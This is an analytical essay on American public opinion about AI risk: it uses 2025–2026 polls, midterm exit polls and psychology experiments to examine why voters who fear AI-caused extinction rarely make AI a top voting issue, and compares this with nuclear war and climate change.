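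So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people much less worried about immediate harms, at least during the few minutes the experiments lasted. But the ratings can't show which worry people would choose if a pollster let them name only one. Someone could rate job losses just as highly after reading about extinction, yet choose extinction.

For the question of underweighting, it matters more whether news about jobs and deepfakes makes people less worried about catastrophe. One group in the experiments read only about immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the existential headlines. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about its other effects, which hints that worries don't crowd each other out, though these people may just be gloomy in general.

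Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but point out that talk of extinction could still affect funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda. This is a good objection because institutions have to divide limited time and money. A committee that holds ten hearings on AI in a year and spends eight on deepfakes has two left for everything else, however worried its members are about extinction.

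In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt several steps in the critics' argument, including the claim that talk of extinction feeds investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the growth and the alarm. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future dangers. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer, but their explanation is plausible.

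Neither paper measures how legislatures or regulators divide their time. If legislatures and regulators have to choose, work on current harms could crowd out work on catastrophe as easily as the reverse. Politicians can regulate deepfakes in campaign ads, as most Americans want, and see the result by the next election. Preventing an AI catastrophe takes longer, and voters may never be able to tell whether it worked.

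## How much does AI count against the other issues people vote on?

Between 3 and 6% of American voters choose AI or its data centers when they can name only one or two issues, far fewer than choose the cost of living, democracy, immigration or health care. But nearly half call AI very important when they rate each issue separately. Both results can be right because the questions differ, and AI's political weight depends on which question better predicts how people vote.

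### What voters bring up themselves

Open-ended questions are the fairest measure, because the pollster can't raise AI's share by listing it or lower it by leaving it out. In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked 2,779 registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district discuss. *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports that 29% gave an economic answer, with 15% naming the cost of living. Another 9% said government ethics and reform, 7% immigration, 5% health care, 4% foreign policy and 4% Trump. AI isn't on Pew's list, which includes every answer that reached 4%.

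AI's share was therefore below 4%, but the published answers add up to only 58%, so it could have been anywhere from just under 4% to close to zero. The question's wording may also have lowered AI's share, because a voter who thinks neither party has anything useful to say about AI might prefer to hear candidates talk about rent.

In December 2025, AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. Of these, 71% listed at least one economic issue, 44% listed immigration and 41% listed health care. Taxes came tenth among the specific issues, with 13%. AI wasn't in the top ten, so no more than 13% can have mentioned it, even though people could give five answers.

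The question was about problems facing the United States and the world "today", and about the government's work in 2026. This wording favors current problems. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe in 2035 would have to decide that the government should start preventing it now, and think to mention it.

AP-NORC's sorting of the answers could have hidden some worry about AI. Software assigned each answer to a category and a person checked the categories, so "AI taking our jobs" may have counted as unemployment, which 14% mentioned. But "AI will kill us all" doesn't fit any of the ten most common categories, so the sorting should hide worries about jobs much more than worries about catastrophe.

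Low expectations of the government may partly explain why few people listed AI, but they can't be the whole explanation, because people listed other problems despite expecting little progress on those either. Only 11% of adults told AP-NORC they were extremely or very confident that the government would make progress on the country's important problems.

### Importance and how badly things are going

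Wlezien objects that "most important problem" questions mix an issue's importance with how badly it is going. Abortion is the clearest example. In 2020, 2% of adults named abortion or women's rights to AP-NORC as a priority for the government. In December 2024, after the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion, 16% did, and a year later 4% did. The importance of abortion to Americans probably changed much less than these shares. The court's decision likely turned an issue people already cared about into a pressing problem, and then other problems came to seem more pressing.

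Abortion is a good comparison for AI because voters rate the two as almost equally important. In October 2026, 46% told Pew Research Center that abortion was very important to their vote, and 44% said the same of AI. Few people would take the 4% who mentioned abortion unprompted as evidence that Americans don't care about it, and the low number who mentioned AI isn't evidence of indifference either. It does suggest that few people have AI in mind when they think about what the government should do next.

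A future catastrophe is at a disadvantage on these questions compared with problems that voters already have and may blame on AI, such as a higher electricity bill or trouble finding a first job. One would therefore expect data centers and jobs to rise in the political rankings before extinction does, even if people cared about all three equally.

Current events also affect which problem people name as most important. The Daily Beast's *CNN's Data Guru Stunned by Americans' Shift on the Economy* reports that 24% named the economy as the country's top problem in Gallup's October 2025 poll, down from 43% a year earlier. The share fell even though inflation was rising and most people disapproved of how Trump was handling the economy. A government shutdown dominated the headlines at the time, and 28% named the government or poor leadership instead. Another 16% named immigration, and 6% named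 health care.

So an issue's share can fall even if the issue hasn't improved. AI also has to compete with new emergencies. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters' top priorities in late October 2026 were the economy, health care and the Iran war, which had begun only earlier that year.

### How the format changes the answer

Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) had voters choose their first and second priorities from a list of 16 issues in random order. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, which put it level with taxes and drug abuse and a little behind the environment and climate change at 6%. The magazine The Argument got a similar result that summer, with 6% placing AI in their top two.

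Some lists of voters' concerns leave AI out. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's exit-poll results for voters' top concern. The six answers add up to exactly 100% and don't include AI, so it almost certainly wasn't an option.

The table compares AI with four larger issues in each format. The categories don't match perfectly, and the polls surveyed different groups at different times, so only the large differences mean much.

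| Issue | Very important to their vote, October 2026 (Pew Research Center) | In top two, June 2026 (Echelon Insights) | One issue in own words, July 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Up to five problems in own words, December 2025 (AP-NORC) | Top concern from six, November 2026 (The Blaze) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and cost of living | 84% | 46% (cost of living) | 29% | 71% | 39% |
| Democracy and government | 73% | 22% (democracy) | 9% (ethics and reform) | 37% (any political issue) | 32% |
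| Health care | 68% | 13% | 5% | 41% | 8% |
| Immigration | 59% | 14% | 7% | 44% | 14% |
| AI | 44% | 4% | Under 4% | 13% or less | Not offered |

Polls that allow only one answer can make even a major issue look unimportant. Politicians have fought over health care for decades, and about two-thirds of voters call it very important. But only 5% named it when Pew asked for a single issue in their own words, and 4% made it their first choice in the Echelon Insights poll. AI's 1% therefore doesn't prove that voters have dismissed AI.

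But the format doesn't explain all of AI's low rank. Many voters seem to consider AI important, though few of them seem to consider it most important. About seven voters call AI very important for every ten who say the same of immigration, but only about three put AI in their top two issues for every ten who put immigration there. If people who considered AI very important felt as strongly about it as people who considered immigration very important, the two ratios should be closer. The comparison with health care is similar.

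### The November 2026 midterms

The midterms produced the widest gap between question formats. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Commentators who doubted that data centers mattered much shared that poll shortly before the election. In exit polls, a majority considered AI data centers crucial or a major factor in their vote. Reason reported both results in "It Was a Data Center Election After All".

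The results are compatible, because a voter can consider several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. In the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of about 80,000 voters, more than half called corruption "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). By contrast, AI data centers reached a majority in the exit polls only when "crucial" and "major" answers were combined. Most voters in the AP survey named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

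In the Reason article, Christian Britschgi makes two arguments against dismissing the 3%. First, he says nobody would have named data centers in 2024, so 3% is a big increase. This is plausible, but it is a guess about 2024. Second, he argues that voters dislike data centers mainly because they could raise electricity prices, so some of the anger shows up in polls as worry about the cost of living. That could be true of some voters, but AI would then matter to them as one more cause of high bills.

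In 41 local ballot initiatives on data centers, mostly proposals for bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, the side opposed to data centers won all but two. But a ballot initiative, rather like an importance rating, lets voters judge one issue without weighing it against others. A voter can block a data center without giving up anything on health care or rent, because those issues are decided in other contests. When she votes for Congress, she has to decide which issues matter more, because a single vote covers them all.

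The evidence from those contests is less clear. Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi thinks candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so opposing them no longer set a Democrat apart. It's also possible that candidates in harder races ran these ads more often, in which case the ads could have helped even though those candidates did worse.

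Party loyalty probably limits the effect as well. In the exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, but CBS News notes that they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. Three percent of voters could decide a close election. If all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 6 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. But voters who already back the candidate they agree with on AI can't move the margin.

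### Why "AI data centers" is a poor measure of AI

Both CBS News and Reason describe the exit-poll item as being about "AI data centers". An item with that wording is about the buildings, whereas voters could have chosen "AI and data centers" because they feared extinction, job losses or a noisy building next door. People who fear superintelligence have a reason to oppose data centers, since AI companies need them to train more powerful models, but many others oppose them for different reasons.

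TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports on a New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters from early September that asked about those reasons. The biggest worry was water use or the environment for 32% and the impact on local communities and resources for 21%. Another 18% generally distrusted or disliked AI, 10% were concerned about AI regulation, and 9% about local jobs and economies. These results also count against Britschgi's claim that electricity prices are the main concern, although some people who mentioned local resources may have been thinking of their bills.

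At most 28% therefore gave a reason that was clearly about AI itself. Suppose that AI data centers were a major factor for 55% of midterm voters, and that those voters had the same mix of reasons as the people in the September poll. The share of all voters for whom data centers were a major factor because of AI would then be

$$0.55 \times 0.28 \approx 15\%$$

The true share could be higher. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centers in their community, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. Some voters may dislike AI first and then mention water because it sounds like a more respectable objection. But a general dislike of AI is very different from fear of a catastrophe, and the exit poll can't show how many of the 15% have that fear.

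### Democrats and Republicans

AI matters more to Democratic voters than to Republican voters, at least when they rate issues separately. In October 2026, 54% of Democratic voters told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote, against 34% of Republican voters. Part of this 20-point gap isn't specific to AI, because Democratic voters called more issues very important overall. They gave that rating to an average of 9.4 of Pew's 16 issues, against 7.3 for Republican voters, an average gap of about 13 points per issue. Saad also reports that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues in Gallup's October poll. This may be partly because their party was out of power and they were unhappy about more things.

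That leaves about 7 points that seem specific to AI. AI ranked ninth among Democratic voters and twelfth among Republican voters. This difference is modest compared with the one on climate policy, where the parties were 51 points apart.

Among Democratic voters, AI rated a point above immigration, 54% to 53%. But these ratings don't measure which issues people think of unprompted. When AP-NORC asked for up to five problems in December 2025, immigration was the most common answer among Democrats, at 37%. AI wasn't in their top five, so at most 18% named it. Immigration may have become less urgent to Democrats over the following ten months, but probably not by enough to close a gap of at least 19 points. Many Democrats seem to consider AI as important as immigration when a pollster mentions both, but to think only of immigration when asked to name problems themselves.

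### Is AI moving up?

There is good evidence that worry about AI has grown, especially about jobs. Quinnipiac found that the share of people who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points in a year. In July 2026, 49% of adults told Pew Research Center they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 44% who were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs.

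It's less clear that AI has gained on other issues. If people become more worried about both AI and prices, AI's rank may not change. Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears can't settle this because earlier editions didn't include AI. The best evidence of a rise would come from asking the same top-issue question every few months, with AI on the list. Echelon Insights' 4% in June is a useful starting point for that comparison.

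AI may also be gaining importance to voters through other issues. A voter who fears losing her job to AI can reasonably choose "jobs and the economy", which 23% of voters in the Echelon Insights poll put in their top two, and her answer would then not count towards AI's share. Politicians could win her vote with a promise about wages or retraining without mentioning AI.

These rankings all come from the United States. Public First's 15-country survey found similar fears about AI elsewhere. But people can fear a technology and still put it far below prices or health care when they vote, so the survey is better evidence that people abroad worry about AI than that they treat it as a priority.

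### How much of this is about catastrophe?

None of the priority measures above isolates catastrophic risk. In the October 2026 poll in The Pulse of NH, 33% of adults saw a high risk of extinction from AI. The share was 40% among Democrats, 34% among independents and 24% among Republicans. But the question measured only belief in the risk, so it doesn't show whether any of those people would vote on it.

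The June poll puts a rough ceiling of 10% on the share of voters who would name an AI catastrophe as their top issue. That counts everyone who chose AI (4%) or "something else" (6%), since voters who cared most about catastrophe had few other options, unlike those who cared about AI and jobs. The real figure is probably well below 10%, because many people who chose AI must have been thinking of its other effects, and those who chose "something else" could have meant many other issues, such as Iran.

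The ceiling may be too low, because a voter who fears an AI-designed virus might have chosen national security, which 8% put in their top two. A pollster could get a better estimate by listing the issue as "artificial intelligence" for a random half of the sample and as "preventing AI from escaping human control or causing mass deaths" for the other half. If nearly as many people chose the second wording as the first, fear of catastrophe would account for much more of AI's importance to voters than the data center polls suggest.

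## Do people who expect a catastrophe treat AI as a top issue?

Few people who expect an AI catastrophe treat AI as a top issue. In June 2026, about 7% of American voters who said AI was likely to cause human extinction named it as one of their two top issues, compared with about 5% of other voters. AI's low rank therefore can't be explained only by a shortage of voters who expect extinction.

### Belief and priority in one poll

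The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Besides the 27% who thought extinction likely and the 6% who had AI in their top two, the magazine reported that 25% thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The other 2% of voters must have done both. The shares who prioritized AI, first among those who expected extinction and then among everyone else, were therefore

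$$\frac{27-25}{27} = \frac{2}{27} \approx 7\%, \qquad \frac{6-2}{100-27} = \frac{4}{73} \approx 5\%$$

If the two answers were unrelated, 27% of the 6% who chose AI would have expected extinction, which is 1.6% of all voters. The reported 2% is only slightly higher. If everyone who chose AI had expected extinction, 22% of the voters who expected extinction would have chosen AI, rather than 7%.

These results are rough because the magazine rounded to whole numbers. The 2% could be between 1% and 3%, so the 7% could be between 4% and 11%, and the 5% between 3% and 8%. When one of those last two figures is at the top of its range, the other is at the bottom, so voters who expect extinction could be three times as likely as others to prioritize AI, or half as likely. Chance adds to the uncertainty, since 2% of the sample is only about 60 people. But even at 11%, roughly nine in ten of the voters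 who expected extinction chose two other issues.

Most of the 6% of voters who prioritize AI probably don't expect extinction. Only about a third of them called it likely, though because of rounding, the share could be anywhere from 15% to 55%.

A single survey also can't show how expecting extinction affects the priority voters give AI, because those who expect it may differ from other voters in ways that hide the effect. In an invented example, 16% of financially comfortable voters who expect extinction prioritize AI, against 7% of other comfortable voters. Among voters who struggle with money, the shares are 4% and 2%. In both groups, expecting extinction at least doubles the chance of prioritizing AI. But if three-quarters of those who expect extinction are struggling, and only a third of other voters are, the overall shares are 7% and 5%, as in the poll. It takes a very lopsided split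 to hide a doubling, so differences like this probably don't fully explain the small gap in the poll. Prioritizing AI could also lead people to expect extinction, as when someone who ranks AI high because it took her job then starts to believe the darker predictions.

### Rent and prices come first

The cost of living is the obvious issue competing with AI for voters' attention. When NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters around the start of March for the two most important issues facing the country, 48% chose inflation and the cost of living. AI wasn't on the list, and only 1% named an issue outside it. In the same poll, 38% said their own finances were getting worse, up from 18% in September 2019. Two weeks after The Argument's poll, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name their top issue in their own words, and the economy came first there too.

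Money worries are a better explanation for why few people choose AI than for why people who expect extinction choose it hardly more often than everyone else. As a hypothetical example, without money worries, 40% of people who expect extinction and 10% of everyone else might put AI in their top two issues. If money worries then pushed AI off the list for three-quarters of those people in each group, the shares would fall to 10% and 2.5%. Both shares are low, but people who expect extinction would still be four times as likely to choose AI. To hide that difference, money worries would have to displace AI much more often among people who expect extinction.

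### Beliefs that don't guide choices

A simpler explanation for the small difference is that many people who call extinction likely don't hold that belief firmly enough for it to affect their other answers. A March 2023 experiment reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. Some of the 568 American participants, chosen at random, took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, which means multiplying the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. One exercise was about an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Everyone then estimated the chance of human extinction this century from any cause. The median estimate was 12% without the lesson and 5% with it.

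People with a settled estimate would have little reason to cut it by more than half after a short course in multiplication. The course might have led them to think more carefully, but that would mean they had not thought carefully about their initial answer of 12%.

The lesson greatly lowered participants' stated estimates of the risk but had no effect on their priorities. Participants weighed preventing extinction against current issues such as health care and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize preventing extinction). The average was −0.68 without the lesson and −0.69 with it. Because participants were randomly assigned to take the lesson or not, this is better evidence about cause than The Argument's poll. However, the lesson also taught that unlikely disasters can deserve priority when the stakes are high enough, which could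 have offset the effect of the lower estimates.

People can also believe firmly in a danger that feels too remote to act on, which is how The Argument's Lakshya Jain explains the gap. The magazine's poll found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI already affects most. This fits his view, although voters may want to protect factory jobs for other reasons.

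Research on other risks is also consistent with this. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites earlier arguments that people focus on risks with memorable examples and so neglect new or very rare ones. Studies of climate change have found that people discount harms that are far in the future or happen to strangers. Human extinction has no memorable example, and people tend to place it far in the future. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, the share of adults who thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely was more than twice as high for the next 50 years as for the next ten.

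Job losses feel much closer than a catastrophe. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they believe that they or someone they know lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that the real share is probably smaller, but voters who believe this can care about the issue even if they are mistaken.

### How bad people think extinction would be

People could also rank extinction low because they don't think it would be as bad as its scale suggests. Schubert and colleagues tested this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. More than four in five ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this group whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second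 and third.

Only 23% of British participants and 19% of Americans chose the second gap. By deaths alone, the majority is right. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first gap is about 6.6 billion deaths and the second about 1.7 billion. But if 80% die, the survivors can rebuild, and if everyone dies, there are no future generations. Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. Counting those, the second gap is larger by a factor of about

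$$\frac{10^{16}}{6.6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.5\ \text{million}$$

Many participants hadn't thought about the long-term consequences. When the researchers added a short reminder of them, the share who chose the second gap rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. When they described a future without war, crime or depression, it rose to 77% and 67%. The reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for. Still, 24 of the 28 people who already considered preventing such catastrophes the most important cause chose the second gap without a reminder.

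However, this can't explain why voters rank extinction below rent. Even a voter who gives no weight to future generations still has to consider the deaths of all 8.3 billion people alive today, including herself and her children.

It may matter more that some people don't call extinction bad. In a March 2024 survey of 251 Americans by Coleman and colleagues, 66% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within 100 years, 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% said it would be good. In the earlier study by Schubert and colleagues, which offered only "bad" and "not bad", 78% chose "bad". Neither online sample is nationally representative. But if voters who expect extinction from AI hold similar views, between a fifth and a third of them may see little reason to prioritize preventing it.

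### How likely it would have to be

People also agree that preventing human extinction from any cause should be the top priority more readily than they rank it above other goals. In July 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 63% of 185 Americans agreed with a statement from Coleman and colleagues that nothing should matter more to governments and society than lowering the risk of human extinction. When people in the 2024 survey ranked this goal against seven others, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

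People were split around that average. The standard deviation of extinction's rank was 2.73, compared with about 2.3 if people had placed it at random from 1 to 8. A spread that large is only possible if many answers are near the two ends, so a fair number of people must have ranked extinction first or close to it, and a larger number last or close to it.

People also think the risk of extinction would have to be fairly high before it became the top priority. In the 2022 survey, the median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to be the very highest priority. For 71% of participants, the required chance was higher than their own estimate, so they can rank something else first without being inconsistent. The median participant still thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risks, over five times what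 they believed it was spending.

The 30% bar is hard to defend. It implies that a one-in-four chance of everyone dying this century, or about 2 billion expected deaths, should come second to something else. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues lowered the bar by first asking people how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should come first. These participants then set a median bar of 9.5% for human extinction, compared with 20% in a comparison group. But their priorities barely moved, from 0.54 to 0.64 on the scale from −3 to +3, which could easily be chance.

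Coleman and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Priorities do seem to move, though not in response to the arguments they tested. The comparison group in this experiment averaged +0.54, so it leaned toward preventing extinction, while the comparison group in the expected-value experiment two months later averaged −0.68 on nearly the same scale. The earlier experiment had just asked people to imagine a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it came about, and the later one had asked them to estimate how likely extinction was. The 1.2-point gap may come from these questions or from who happened to sign up, but it is far larger than the effect of either lesson.

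The high bar also can't account for most of the responses in The Argument's poll if people meant what they said. A voter who calls extinction "likely" in the usual sense puts its probability above 50%, well over the median bar. Either many of these voters meant a much smaller chance, or they don't set priorities by comparing a probability with a bar.

### Whether anyone can do anything

Few people seem to think human extinction is impossible to prevent. Voters who thought that about an AI catastrophe would have no reason to vote on it. In 2022, 92% of Americans surveyed said humanity could act to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. People in the 2024 survey rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, companies' at 4.9 and a typical citizen's at 3.0.

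In early 2026, 65% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. This also suggests that most adults think regulation could help.

But people can think the government could help and still expect it to fail. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view that has changed little since 2023. CBS News found similar doubts in every age group and at every education level, although Republicans were divided. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In another Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A voter who wants the industry to oversee AI may worry a great deal about it without considering it a matter for her representative.

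The low rating for typical citizens can't explain why voters put rent above AI. One vote almost never decides an election, which is a reason not to vote at all, but it applies equally to both issues. A sense of powerlessness could explain the ranking only if voters thought politicians could do less about AI than about rent. Some probably do, since they can remember governments building homes or capping rents but have never seen one contain a dangerous AI system.

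### Parties that offer no choice

Even voters who trust government to reduce the risk have little reason to vote on the issue unless they think one candidate would do more about it than the other. Most Americans don't trust one party more than the other on AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about 4 in 10 adults said they trust neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 said they trust both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle it.

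In the NBC News poll from March, 57% of voters similarly said that the parties were equally good on AI or that neither was good. The table compares AI with other issues in that poll. The two questions label some issues slightly differently. For example, the health care option in the list of top issues covered only the cost of premiums.

| Issue | One party would do better | Both the same, or neither good | Among the two most important issues |
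|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 83% | 17% | 36% |
| Immigration | 80% | 19% | 25% |
| Economy | 80% | 19% | 24% |
| Health care | 76% | 24% | 21% |
| Crime | 72% | 28% | 10% |
| AI | 39% | 57% | Not offered |

The fewer voters see a difference between the parties on an issue, the lower it ranks. If this holds beyond these five issues, AI should rank very low. But five issues is a small sample. Low priority may also be part of the reason voters see little difference, since parties probably take clear positions on the issues that voters already care about.

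The cost of living remains one of the biggest issues in the country, even though many young adults trust neither party to bring it down. Axios found that when young adults were asked which party they trusted more to do so, 36% said neither, 26% said the Democrats and 22% said the Republicans. This suggests that distrust of both parties isn't enough to stop voters from treating an issue as important.

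Some of the apparent neutrality on AI is also shallow. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Almost everyone picked a party, most likely because the poll didn't offer "neither" as an answer. Many voters evidently lean at least weakly toward one party on AI, probably the one they prefer in general.

### Which of these reasons are mistakes?

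If people who call extinction likely don't really believe it, then giving AI low priority is consistent with what they do believe. They may still overestimate or underestimate the risk.

For people who do believe it, distance is only a partial excuse. Take a voter who gives extinction a 50% chance and expects it in 50 years. That is 4.15 billion expected deaths, and discounting them at 3% a year still leaves

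$$\frac{4.15\ \text{billion}}{1.03^{50}} \approx 950\ \text{million}$$

Someone who cares about other people could hardly rank a catastrophe they expect below the price of groceries merely because it is far off. A 75-year-old who votes only on what will affect her personally could do so without misjudging the risk, because her ranking reflects whose lives matter to her. Ignoring a danger because it has no memorable example is a clearer mistake. Nobody could remember a past human extinction, so the lack of such memories is no evidence of how likely one is.

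Someone who may lose her home this winter has good reason to put money worries ahead of AI. The reason is weaker for a voter who is annoyed by prices but can afford them, if she really thinks AI will probably kill her children.

Sincere doubts about government and the parties are the best defense of people who expect a catastrophe but don't treat AI as a top issue. These doubts justify how people vote better than they justify what people tell pollsters. A voter who sees no difference between two candidates on AI can sensibly choose between them on health care, but that gives her no reason to tell a pollster that health care is the more important problem.

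A rough calculation shows how much these excuses could matter. Start with the 25% of voters who expected extinction and left AI out of their top two. About two-thirds of Coleman and colleagues' participants said extinction would be bad, and about two-thirds of another of their groups leaned toward thinking that society can meaningfully reduce the risk. If those shares hold for the 25% and have no bearing on each other, the voters who have both a reason to care and a reason to hope make up

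$$0.25 \times 0.67 \times 0.67 \approx 11\%$$

of the electorate. If 39% of those see one party as better on AI, as in the NBC News poll, only about 4% of voters fail to prioritize AI despite also having a party to vote for. The shares come from different surveys, and people who expect extinction may well be more alarmed by it than other people, which would raise both figures. Counting only the voters who meant "likely" literally would lower them.

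## What turns a widespread worry into a political priority?

Low political priority is normal for a danger that people fear but haven't yet experienced. Far more Americans worried about nuclear war in the 1980s, and have worried about climate change since then, than named either as the country's main problem, so AI's low rank is weak evidence that the public is unusually careless about it. But an issue's rank can rise. In January 1986, 11% of Americans named nuclear war and the arms race as the most pressing problem, and data centers went from barely an issue to the subject of 41 local ballot measures in about a year.

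### Nuclear war in the 1980s

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, according to Gallup figures in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that about 70% of people rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average saw a one-in-three chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes, in effect their estimated chance of dying in one. Fiske points out that a cancer diagnosis with the same odds of death would upset most people considerably.

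Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war. In one survey, 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but the typical supporter didn't write to a politician, give money or even sign a petition. The 11% from January 1986 comes from a Gallup poll in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Unemployment and the fear of recession drew 18%, and the budget deficit 11%.

AI does somewhat worse than nuclear war did, even allowing for how many people expect each one. Fewer than 4% of voters named AI in their own words in July 2026, and 27% had called extinction from AI likely in early June. Dividing the share who named each danger by the share who expected it gives

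$$\frac{11}{52} \approx 21\% \ \text{for nuclear war}, \qquad \frac{4}{27} \approx 15\% \ \text{at most for AI}$$

This comparison is rough. The people who named nuclear war weren't necessarily the ones who expected it, and the two Gallup polls were two years apart. The share who expected it had fallen from 52% to 29% by 1989, so it was probably already below 52% in 1986, which would make the gap between nuclear war and AI wider.

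Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, asked Americans why they hadn't chosen nuclear war as the most important danger facing the country. The most common explanation, quoted by Rendall (2022) in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, was that nuclear war was "something to worry about for the distant future", while unemployment, inflation or budget cuts were already problems.

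Rendall argues that this way of thinking can continue until the war arrives. He considers an annual risk of nuclear war closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At exactly 1% a year, the risk over a four-year presidential term and over fifty years would be

$$1-0.99^{4} \approx 4\%, \qquad 1-0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

A 4% chance is not small, but a voter can easily think "probably not this time" and vote on inflation instead. If voters do that at every election, nobody addresses the 39% risk.

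Feeling powerless probably mattered too. Rendall describes a survey of University of New Hampshire students in which 44% saw at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000. More than half said they were involved in causes such as human rights and the environment, but only 12% were involved in anything directly related to the nuclear arms race, a difference that general apathy can't explain. Fiske found no evidence that people expected their own actions on nuclear war to have any effect, and Rendall cites research suggesting that people take a problem more seriously if they think it has a fairly easy solution.

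Still, the fear seems to have been sincere. In telephone surveys from 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, as one would expect if they doubted they would live to spend it. Poverty or general gloom could explain both answers. But if fear of war did affect saving, people can believe something firmly enough to act on it in private without making it a political priority. The same could be true of some voters who expect AI to cause human extinction.

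Forgetting to mention nuclear war does not fully explain its low ranking either. In January 1963, three months after the Cuban missile crisis, an academic survey asked Americans to pick the top problem from a list of eight. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports that 24% chose the danger of world war and 31% chose communism in the United States.

Many Americans still expect nuclear war, but few name it as a top political priority. In a more recent YouGov poll, 46% thought it likely that the US will get into a nuclear war within ten years. But when Pew asked voters in July 2026 which issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, nuclear war didn't reach 4% as a separate answer. Foreign policy barely reached 4%, and that category may have included a few people worried about nuclear weapons.

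### Climate change and the word "today"

Polls on climate change show how much the usual question about the country's most important problem understates concern about future dangers. In September 2009, *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned 906 adults to answer one of four versions of the question in their own words. The differences below therefore come from the wording or from chance.

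| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, assuming nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% | 2% |

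Each change of wording raised climate's share, and climate came first with the last version. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November had similar results, with 2% naming climate or the environment when asked the traditional question and 21% when asked the last version. Results from the traditional question alone would have suggested that hardly any Americans cared about the issue.

Someone can think climate change will be the worst problem in 2060 and still want Congress to deal with unemployment first, so we can't conclude that a quarter of Americans wanted climate change to be the government's top priority. The telephone survey also asked how much effort the federal government should put into serious future problems, and 76% answered "a great deal" or "a lot". But that question covered all future problems at once and didn't ask people to give anything up.

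The last version could better show how many people see AI as the main long-term danger, and no national poll seems to have used it since AI became a major subject of public debate. But AI's share might not rise as climate's did. Nuclear weapons stayed at 3% or below in every version, so asking about the future seems to raise the share only for dangers that people already associate with the future.

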